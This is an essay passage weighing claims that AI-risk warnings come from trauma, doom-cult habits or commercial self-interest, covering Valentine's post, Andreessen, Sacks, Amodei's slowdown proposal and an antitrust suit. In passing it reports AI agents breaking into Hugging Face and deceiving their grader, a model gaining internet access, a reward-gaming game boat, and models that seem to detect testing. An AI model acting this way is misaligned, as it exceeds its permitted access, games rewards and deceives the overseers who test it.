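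### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, studied the AI safety community as a sociologist. From the spring of 2022, she and her colleagues looked at what the field's funders paid for and what came of it. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed 2023) describes four things that hold the field together: online forums and career advice, professional forecasting, research papers, and competitions with prizes of up to $1 million. Someone who reads Bostrom's book can find a forum where people are discussing it, and then a careers service that steers readers towards jobs in AI safety. Newcomers who don't share the founders' philosophy still pass through institutions that the founders shaped.

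She also found it odd that when an AI system does better than forecast, some people in the field take this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than safety work, which then needs more money. It would be worth finding out whether the same people ask for less money when a system does worse than forecast.

Ahmed describes where the belief came from and how it spreads, and she worries that it will crowd out other views, but she does not argue that it is false. She mistakenly writes that this idea of safety concerns a future hundreds of years away, whereas most of the people she studied expect the danger within decades. Princeton CITP, the centre where she worked, went further when it announced one of her talks, calling an understanding of this culture "crucial to evaluating these claims".

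Whether researchers who warn about AI reached their views independently is crucial to one part of the evaluation. Suppose ten researchers each warn the senator from earlier sections, and each warning alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If their views are independent, the ratios multiply to about 58, and her estimate of the danger should rise from 10 per cent to about 86. If nine of them simply took the view from the tenth, she has in effect heard one warning, and her estimate should rise only to 14. Learning that the researchers share funders, forums and friends should move her from 86 towards 14, but it gives her no reason to go below 10. Those ties make the researchers more likely to be right or wrong together, but they aren't evidence that the researchers are wrong.

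A sociologist would need to compare the AI safety community with others to show that its habits produce error. Cancer researchers also have funders, conferences and prizes. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the paper from the Princeton project, leaves parallel communities aside to describe this one in detail. AI ethics researchers, who often accuse the AI safety community of insularity, also write mostly with one another.

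AI safety may still be worse than most fields in this respect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world outside universities, people worried about AI risk escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Their funding, at least, has become more varied. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national bodies entered a field that had depended on one donor. These bodies will add independent opinions only if they hire some people from outside the existing community.

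### Valentine's stop-loss order

A more personal version of the charge came from inside the rationalist movement. Michael Smith, who writes as Valentine, joined in 2011, helped to found its training organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, in 2012, and left in 2018. In his profile on LessWrong, the movement's main forum, he writes that he realised in 2020 that he had been using the fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In mid-2025 he published *Consider chilling out in 2028* on the forum.

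Valentine thinks that AI poses a real problem, but the desperate tone of the discussion seems to him to have a different source. His father used to say that people who can't face their own deaths project the fear onto the world. Valentine himself guesses that many very clever people may have suffered some distress as infants, before they had words or even a sense of time, and that it now affects how they see reality. On this account, describing the end of the world is a way of crying to be held. When others reply that it is terrifying, the infant feels heard but not comforted, and has to cry louder. He compares the result to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise for ever.

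So he proposed what he called a collective stop-loss order, after an investor's instruction to a broker to sell if the price falls to a set level. He said the community should pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 arrives and "the situation feels basically like it does today". He admitted that he couldn't define that condition and asked readers to help. Later in the post he described it differently, as seeing "more evidence of increasing direness than of actual manifest doom". He chose January 2028 because by then people would know how much *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI takeover, had got right.

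Many readers objected to the date. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, wrote that most people he knew with fairly short timelines expected the critical period around 2032 to 2037, so about 80 per cent of recorded predictions implied a quiet 2028. Another commenter suggested 2032 or 2034, after growth in computing power should have slowed. A third pointed out that an uneventful 2028 would show that AI was taking longer, but would be very little evidence of how dangerous it would be on arrival. Valentine conceded that he had misjudged what people were predicting. He added that it began to sound like astrology if nobody could tell for at least a decade whether the community was fooling itself.

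One commenter found the trauma theory "too much like Bulverism". Valentine replied that he did not mean to make everyone who disagreed with him automatically wrong, and that he wanted people to name signs that would later show whether he was right. Another commenter summarised the post as reasoning that because the members of a group arguing that AI is dangerous are traumatised, their argument is flawed and they can't see that it is. This commenter asked how the same argument, made by people outside LessWrong, could become wrong because LessWrong had adopted it. Somebody else wrote that the danger does not depend on whether Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the others "were held as a baby".

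Valentine answered that he was claiming only that bad psychological influences were at work, and that they make it harder to see what is real. He put the chance that AI risk is nothing but projection close to zero. He is therefore not guilty of Bulverism in the strict sense, since he doesn't start by assuming that people worried about AI are wrong. But he does call them unreliable, which requires evidence of the trauma, and he has none. He even says he isn't sure that anything of the kind is going on. When a reader who considered himself more traumatised than most of the community said that he expected AI to take longer than they did, Valentine replied that most trauma doesn't make people alcoholics either, which makes his theory so flexible that no individual case could count against it.

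Valentine made a stronger point when he said that the community can't tell whether it is in danger or in the grip of a shared terror from how compelling it finds arguments for doom, since it would find them compelling either way. But both could easily be true, as in his own example of someone having a panic attack in a building that really is on fire. The sensible thing for that person to do is to ask somebody calmer. One commenter in effect did this by citing the 2023 statement on extinction risk organised by the Center for AI Safety, whose signatories included many leading AI researchers, most of whom had no history on LessWrong.

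The best comment proposed a test that could be run now. If dread drives the community, its members should spend too much time guessing when AI will arrive, which is thrilling but of limited practical use, and too little on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, which is useful but emotionally dull. The commenter's impression was that most people in AI safety fit Valentine's description. The publication record suggests otherwise, at least for researchers. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that scientific attention to interpretability runs about 37 times ahead of the roughly $1 million it received in grants. Another reader suggested giving people a standard mood questionnaire before and after they become convinced of the danger. This would be inexpensive, but it would measure how they feel, not whether their feelings are justified.

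### How his condition stands in December 2026

With 13 months to go, the two versions of Valentine's condition no longer give the same result. The situation no longer feels much as it did in mid-2025. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published in October 2026 by the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams, built on a proof by an Anthropic model to refute two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One reader in the 2025 discussion said he would cut his estimate that current methods can reach superintelligence from 80 per cent to 70 if no AI had produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027, and he now has no reason to do so.

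Valentine had also guessed that by 2028 people would be saying that timelines were a little longer than they once thought, but that AGI was still just around the corner. At first he seemed to be right. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told him in the comments that his own forecast had slipped by about a year, to an even chance by the end of 2028. In November 2026, however, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress a great deal.

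By the second wording, however, the condition is well on the way to being met, since there is more direness and no manifest doom. OpenAI describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) how it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days this autumn after one of them gained limited access to the internet. If by January 2028 AI is much stronger, several more such incidents have happened and humanity has survived, Valentine could use his own words to say that the tone is still looping, and the worried could use them to say that things are getting worse.

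A better condition would assess the facts separately from the community's mood. The community could list now the capabilities and incidents that would justify more alarm, and check later whether alarm had grown without them. Over the past 18 months, alarm has grown along with capabilities and incidents, as we would expect if the danger were real. A nervous community watching rapid progress might react the same way, so this neither refutes nor supports Valentine.

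### Prophecies that failed

The examples of the UFO cult and the stop-loss order both rest on an older argument that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. Valentine's parents had lived through warnings about unbreathable air, overpopulation, the Y2K bug, climate change and the Mayan calendar, and they sighed at each new one.

The argument from failed prophecies is statistically reasonable. If 100 prophecies of the end of the world have failed and nobody knows anything else about the next one, Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook way of estimating a chance from past results, gives it a probability of 1 in 102. That is far below what most people who worry about AI believe. But about 1 per cent is still a high chance of everyone dying, and the record could only ever contain failed prophecies, because nobody would have survived to record a true one.

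The difficulty is in the words "nobody knows anything else". A statistician has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to group the new one with, and the parents' list shows how much depends on that choice. The Mayan prophecy was false. Programmers spent years repairing the Y2K bug, so the quiet New Year proves little about whether the warning was right. Climate change is happening. Someone who instead counted warnings by scientists about a technology they were building would find a much shorter and more mixed list. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was unfounded, but in June 1945 some Manhattan Project physicists also warned of a nuclear arms race, which did follow.

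Forecasts of when AI will arrive have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Hanson's forecast of 2023 erred in the other direction, so there is good reason to distrust both early and late dates. But not all forecasters keep pushing the date back. One of Valentine's commenters first thought about superintelligence in the 2000s and expected it between 2035 and 2045. He had abandoned that forecast by about 2018 because nothing like ChatGPT had appeared, and returned to it when ChatGPT came out.

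The long list of failures does show that movements predicting doom arise easily whether or not the danger is real. The fact that many clever people in California are frightened is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of danger. A reader of Valentine's post recommended *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 study of a UFO group whose members supposedly believed more strongly, and began to seek converts, after a predicted flood failed to come. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Thomas Kelly, who had worked through newly unsealed archives, argued in 2025 that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date and that its members soon gave up their beliefs afterwards.

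## The charge of commercial self-interest, 2023 to 2026

The accusation that people warn about AI to make money is easier for outsiders to check than a charge of projection. It is aimed mostly at companies and their executives, who lobby for particular laws, sell shares and answer lawsuits in public, and it does not depend on a theory about anyone's childhood or ancestors.

### Baptists and bootleggers

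Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, made the charge in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He divided the people calling for AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules. The main bootleggers, he wrote, were chief executives who hoped the government would protect a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source software. He added that anyone who draws a salary or a grant for spreading alarm is probably a bootlegger too. In his account, the Baptists make the moral case for regulation and the bootleggers get the law they wanted. As an example, he cited the American banking rules that followed the 2008 crash, and said that the biggest banks grew after those rules were introduced.

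The terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" come from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked for federal regulators and tried in 1983 to explain why some regulations last. His example was laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because customers then had to buy from them. A politician could please both groups with one law while talking only about morality. The theory also suggests which details of a law to check, since bootleggers would support Sunday closing but not a serious search for illegal stills.

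Yandle was explaining why laws pass, and his theory leaves open whether the Baptists were right about drink. Andreessen argued separately that AI is only mathematics and code, and no more likely to come alive than a toaster, but the bootlegger analogy does not support that claim. The analogy is also loose in one respect, because Yandle's bootleggers kept quiet and let the Baptists make the public case, whereas AI executives issue many of the warnings about AI themselves.

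Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, gave a longer list of incentives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch. He wrote that large companies can use fear to burden competitors, including those that give their models away, and that entrepreneurs can impress investors by implying that a technology able to destroy the world must be valuable. Alarm also attracts attention, lets companies and legislators present themselves as saviours, and creates customers for firms that sell help with compliance. Ng also said he had watched people begin with mild statements, receive some praise and grow steadily more alarmist, partly because they felt they had to be consistent with their earlier statements.

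This last mechanism is the most interesting on the list because dated statements could confirm it. Researchers could compare people who issued similar warnings in the same year to see whether those who attracted attention became more alarmed than those who did not. Both groups would have seen the same progress in AI.

Ng's letter begins as Bulverism as Lewis defined it. He assumes that takeover scenarios owe more to science fiction than to science, then asks why knowledgeable people believe them and answers with a list of incentives. People who quote this list should also quote his ending, where he says that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess" and that he therefore prefers to argue about what a policy would do, such as whether it would stifle open-source software.

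### Sacks and Clark

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but Clark wrote that people who turn on the light today find real creatures. He meant AI systems, which their makers grow more than design, and which sometimes seem to know when someone is testing them. One of his examples was a boat in a video game, which he and his colleague Dario Amodei had described in 2016. The boat's makers had rewarded it for points, so it kept circling to hit the same targets, caught fire, and never finished the race. Clark called himself an optimist who was also deeply afraid.

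David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture means that a company or industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups, but he did not mention the boat.

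Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a public statement a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense for the company. The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about SB 53. The remark about customers is weaker, because a start-up that pays to use Anthropic's models is in a different position from one that wants to build a competing model. Amodei was also answering a claim about his motives with another claim about his motives, which is hard to avoid once someone has questioned them.

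### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The quarrel grew much larger on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models, so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up AI development since about the summer. His second was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents, during an internal test of hacking skill, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then tried to deceive the program grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

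Dario Amodei's plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with nearly as much access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, which would require government help. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

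Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that one interpretation of the essay was that it was a marketing ploy for the sale, though he chose to take Amodei at his word. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* allowed that Amodei might have benevolent intentions but said Anthropic would be the one to benefit.

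Sacks had a cleverer reply, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, because their two companies already led the industry and needed nobody's permission. Doing so would earn them goodwill, he said, but if they demanded their preferred regulations first, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or a trick for the election season.

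Unlike most diagnoses, this one came with a test. Sacks wanted a company's refusal to slow down alone to show that its motive was commercial, but a company sincerely worried about safety might refuse too. Suppose two companies share the lead. If both race, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, and if both slow down it is 4 per cent. If only one slows down, the chance is 9 per cent, because the other carries on, and the cautious company loses half its customers. A company that cares only about money will refuse to slow down alone but welcome a joint slowdown, which saves it the cost of competing. A company that cares about both safety and its own survival may well do the same, because slowing down alone would lose it half its customers and reduce the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The test would distinguish the sincere company from the purely commercial one only if the sincere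 company cared enough about that reduction to accept the loss.

Sacks made a different objection on CBS News, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He could not see why Amodei would run a leading AI company if he thought such AI would end humanity, and said that Amodei should explain how to make it safe or "step aside". Many people outside the industry who worry about AI ask the same question. Amodei answers that other people will build the technology anyway, and that how dangerous it becomes depends on the choices of whoever builds it. This is a coherent reason to run an AI company, but someone who badly wanted to run one would also find it persuasive.

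### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all such subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026) sets out their case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on the day of Amodei's essay, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly responded favourably. The subscribers say that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to progress more slowly than competition would make them. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

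The subscribers do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also takes AI risk seriously. He said that AI could kill everybody if self-interested private agreements governed its safety.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, and in his essay he asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Sacks called the request a pretence that antitrust law had to be waived so that the companies could form a cartel. Good motives are not a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule under which American engineers refused to bid against one another on price. The engineers had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this as a justification for suppressing competition.

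The case is still at an early stage. In October, the subscribers opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate, as Mathur-Ashton reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026). That ruling does not address whether the companies made an illegal agreement. If the case goes far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal messages, those could be much better evidence about motives than anything the two sides have said on X.

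### What each explanation predicts

President Trump asked whether the heads of any other industry had ever lobbied for rules that would ruin their own companies. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and benefit from it. An executive who asks for rules may therefore be acting out of ordinary self-interest. But an executive who sincerely feared his own product would also ask for rules, so the request alone is almost no evidence of his motive. The two explanations do differ on other points.

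| | If the aim is capture | If the concern is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the company supports | The cost falls mainly on rivals and newcomers | The cost falls where the danger is, including on the company |
| When the worry began | Once there was a business to protect | Possibly long before |
| When the worry becomes expensive | The company drops it or finds exceptions | The company keeps acting on it, at least in part |
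| People with nothing to gain | Few share the worry, or they got it from the companies | Many share it for their own reasons |

Real companies may fall between the columns.

### Who would pay for the rules

The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies because only rich ones can afford to comply. The arithmetic supports this. If a law cost every company $20 million a year, a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold would pay up to 4 per cent of its revenue. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would pay less than 0.1 per cent.

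Whether a slowdown would help the leading company depends on how the government designs it. Suppose the leader is four months ahead. Under a ceiling, nobody may train a model beyond a certain level until safety work has caught up. The leader reaches the ceiling first, and if it waits there for three months while its rival keeps going, its lead shrinks to one month. Under a speed limit that halves everyone's pace, the rival needs eight months to get where the leader is now. So a leader interested only in profit should ask for the speed limit and oppose the ceiling.

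In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He also proposed blocking models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety, as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a rule would affect Anthropic as early as any other developer. But he also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what someone who suspects regulatory capture would expect him to want.

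An earlier fight in California is better evidence, because companies had to take sides on an actual bill. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of models costing over $100 million take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though on Andreessen's theory the largest companies should have welcomed it as a way to create a cartel. Anthropic sacrificed little by asking for amendments that would have weakened the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After the legislature adopted some of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

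### Whether the worry came before the company

Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he and several colleagues published that year, supports that date. It describes how badly specified goals lead AI systems into accidents, though it deals more with cleaning robots than with extinction. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk compared AI to a summoned demon in 2014. They can't have invented the concern to protect AI companies they had not yet founded, although all three already had careers or investments in technology.

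The proposal to slow AI down is much newer than the concern about its risks. In January 2026 Amodei still called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because the method for building it was simple and authoritarian states would carry on. Eight months later he proposed a slowdown. By then AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had occurred, either of which could change an honest person's mind. But Anthropic had also taken the lead, and a slowdown is more attractive to the leading company than to one trying to catch up. We therefore can't tell from his change of mind whether he was responding to the evidence or to Anthropic's commercial interest.

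### Whether it survives a cost

Individuals have made the clearest sacrifices. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.) Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the AI race could threaten humanity by the end of the decade, and some of his colleagues publicly supported him. These people spoke out against their own interests, which makes it very hard to believe that people inside the industry are only pretending to be worried. Their cases are weaker evidence about the executives who stayed, because a company could have many sincere employees and still lobby out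 of commercial self-interest.

Anthropic has also quarrelled with people who could hurt it. Moran reports that it clashed with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 over agreements on the military use of its models. Such agreements have little to do with extinction, but the clash suggests that the company will sometimes offend a powerful customer. Anthropic also spent a year antagonising the White House, which would be unwise if it hoped to capture federal regulators. Sacks could reply that it hoped instead to capture state regulators or a future administration.

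The step that looked costliest came on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. It acted alone, as Sacks had challenged it to do. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company moved technical staff to safety work and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Amodei spoke of "costly delays" and said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He said he would extend the postponement if safety progress by January did not satisfy him.

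The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the stakes of Amodei and his six co-founders at nearly $150 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. The rise of $14.57 a share therefore made them about $26 billion richer on paper. A one-day rise in a newly listed company's shares can have many causes, and Amodei could not have been sure how investors would react. Still, a step followed by such a large gain is poor evidence that he is willing to suffer for his beliefs.

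Amodei has always acknowledged that caution can be good for business. His strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "race to the top", depends on it. The company adopts a responsible practice that attracts recruits and customers, and competitors copy the practice so as not to lose them. Sacks made nearly the same point as an accusation when he wrote that buyers already avoid unpredictable models and that a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to enormous liability. If both men are right, a purely commercial company in Anthropic's position would adopt many of the same safety measures.

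Warnings also create legal risk for the companies that issue them. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. An executive who has spent years describing such harm has made it much easier to prove that the company knew of the danger.

Other parts of Anthropic's conduct look more like a race than a slowdown. It has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, which it will struggle to pay for unless it keeps selling better models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. The money the founders stand to make may matter less than it appears, since Amodei wrote in January that they had all pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. But people can also want to win, or to decide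 how the technology turns out, and a pledge to charity doesn't remove those motives.

### People with no shares to sell

People who do not profit from the worry have plainly shared it. Turing and Wiener had no AI companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that sells no models, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* for slowing American AI development to reduce existential risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic faces growing criticism from the AI safety community, which it once counted as its closest ally. This criticism would be surprising if the companies had invented the danger for their own benefit, because their independent allies should then be content with the companies' proposals.

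Some of these outsiders are less separate from the companies than they look. The American Conservative notes that METR, by its own account, takes no money from AI companies, but that it has received some from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. METR's agreement with Anthropic should count for less because of such ties, just as the ten researchers' agreement did in the earlier example because they shared funders and friends. The ties don't affect Wiener's argument, and they are an unlikely explanation for why METR published evidence that Anthropic was speeding up.

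This evidence weighs heavily against the idea that AI companies made up the danger. It gives more support to the narrower charge that they prefer versions of safety that suit them. Andreessen's two categories obscure this because they separate the sincere from the self-interested, when the same person can be both. Someone who believes the world is safer with a careful company in the lead will want that company to have money, influence and a say in the rules, and so will someone who only wants the money. The reasoning is much the same as in instrumental convergence, and it makes a company's final goal hard to infer from its intermediate ones.

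### A conflict of interest needs no diagnosis

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) accepts nearly everything that Sacks denies. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, and he agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares, and he objects to letting the AI industry shape the rules that govern it, whatever its leaders feel.

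Judges follow the same principle when they step aside from a relative's case. Nobody has to prove that a judge would have favoured her brother. She steps aside because, even if she is entirely honest, she would find it hard to notice a small bias in herself and others would find it hard to check for one. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release involves dozens of judgements about ambiguous tests. Biases as modest as the ones Thaler measured could add up across those judgements without anybody acting in bad faith.

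Karpf applies this to the evaluators. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the government places them in the banks and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside entry-level staff who earn around $400,000 a year. If the evaluator earns far less, Karpf expects him to apply for a job there eventually, and if he earns as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. His worry looks reasonable given that, according to The American Conservative, Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it $1 billion over five years.

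The accord that Amodei and five other technology executives signed with Trump in September has the same weakness. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee both, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce it in court.

Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to make the other leading companies accept evaluators, and in November Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. These proposals answer part of the objection, but Karpf would still want to know who writes the tests, and he suspects that Amodei only supports rules that Anthropic already follows. Karpf's own remedy has a difficulty too, because Stigler's theory is about government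 regulators, and an agency that depends on the companies for expertise and for its staff's future jobs could end up serving them.

Sacks and Karpf both discuss Anthropic's interests but draw opposite conclusions. Sacks thinks that the companies should control their own models and face lawsuits if they fail, and that the public is close to panic. Karpf thinks the companies shouldn't be in charge of the pace, and his case gets stronger if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says. A conflict of interest is a reason to move a decision to someone else, but it gives no reason to think the danger is small. In January, when Anthropic has to choose whether to begin training its next model, Amodei will judge whether its safety work has gone well enough.

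## The same charge against sceptics: ignorance, denial and pay

People who worry about AI risk psychologise too. They say that sceptics have a financial reason not to see the danger, can't bear to think about it, or haven't read the arguments. Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 99 per cent, makes all three charges in *AI Risk Skepticism*. He begins by listing names that sceptics have called his side, including "fearmongers" and "AI weenies", then suggests calling the most extreme sceptics "AI risk deniers". He also posted the paper under the title *AI Risk Denialism*. He does call sceptics ethical and very smart, and he answers more than 30 of their objections, though mostly in a few sentences each.

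### Salaries and campaign money

The novelist Upton Sinclair wrote that a man will seldom understand something "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it". Yampolskiy applies this to AI researchers and executives, whose careers, grants and shares could suffer if governments restricted AI. He compares them to the tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe and the oil companies that dismissed climate change despite knowing better.

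The comparison combines two accusations. Sinclair's man honestly fails to understand, whereas the tobacco executives understood and lied. Internal documents showed this, and anyone who accuses an AI company of lying needs documents too. Self-deception is a more plausible charge against company scientists, but it is harder to prove. The closest thing to direct evidence in Yampolskiy's paper is an anecdote. After a paper described how someone could deliberately build a malevolent AI, some senior researchers told its authors that they were worried about its effect on the field's funding. This suggests that money influenced what those researchers wanted published, but it doesn't show that money influenced what they believed.

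Investors' interests are better documented. The super PAC Leading the Future, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, began work in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its funding at $125 million. About $100 million of that is tied to Andreessen's venture capital firm, which has a large stake in OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The other $25 million came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Meta separately announced plans to put $65 million into state races.

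The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in a congressional primary in June. Bores had about $15 million of help from Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic. He lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

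Leading the Future spent at least $54 million over the whole campaign, and Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many of them were in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

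So people with large investments in AI companies want lighter rules and will pay to get them. It is much less clear whether the money also produced their opinions about extinction. An investor who already thinks AI is safe will invest more in it, in which case the belief came before the stake. Someone can also oppose a law and still fear the technology. Brockman works under Altman, who was warning about superhuman AI before OpenAI existed. And the campaign offers few opinions about AI risk to explain. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future planned advertisements about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant not mentioning AI.

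Sinclair's remark does give the senator a good reason to discount reassurance from people with a stake. In the earlier table, silence from the expert who would lose his bonus by warning lowered her estimate of the danger only from 10 per cent to 8. Reassurance from a person in that position should move her about as little, because he would probably offer it whether or not the danger was real. Andreessen can hardly object, since he thinks anyone who is paid a salary to spread alarm is probably a bootlegger. But the senator would be wrong to take an investor's reassurance as a sign of danger.

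### "AI denialism"

Turing described the second charge, denial, in 1950 under the heading "Heads in the Sand". He wrote that some people hope and believe machines can't think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He thought this argument too flimsy to need refuting, and guessed that it would appeal most to intellectuals, because they value the power of thought more than other people do. Yampolskiy quotes a modern version from the risk researcher Seth Baum, who says that a machine that could outperform people would threaten their sense of their own worth, so some of them may reject information about it even if it is true.

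By 2025 the charge had a name, "AI denialism". Late that year Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, wrote in VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* that the public was going through the first stage of grief at the prospect of losing its "cognitive supremacy". He called talk of an AI bubble "a societal defense mechanism". In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk called attempts to play down the AI revolution "little more than cope", meaning beliefs people hold for comfort.

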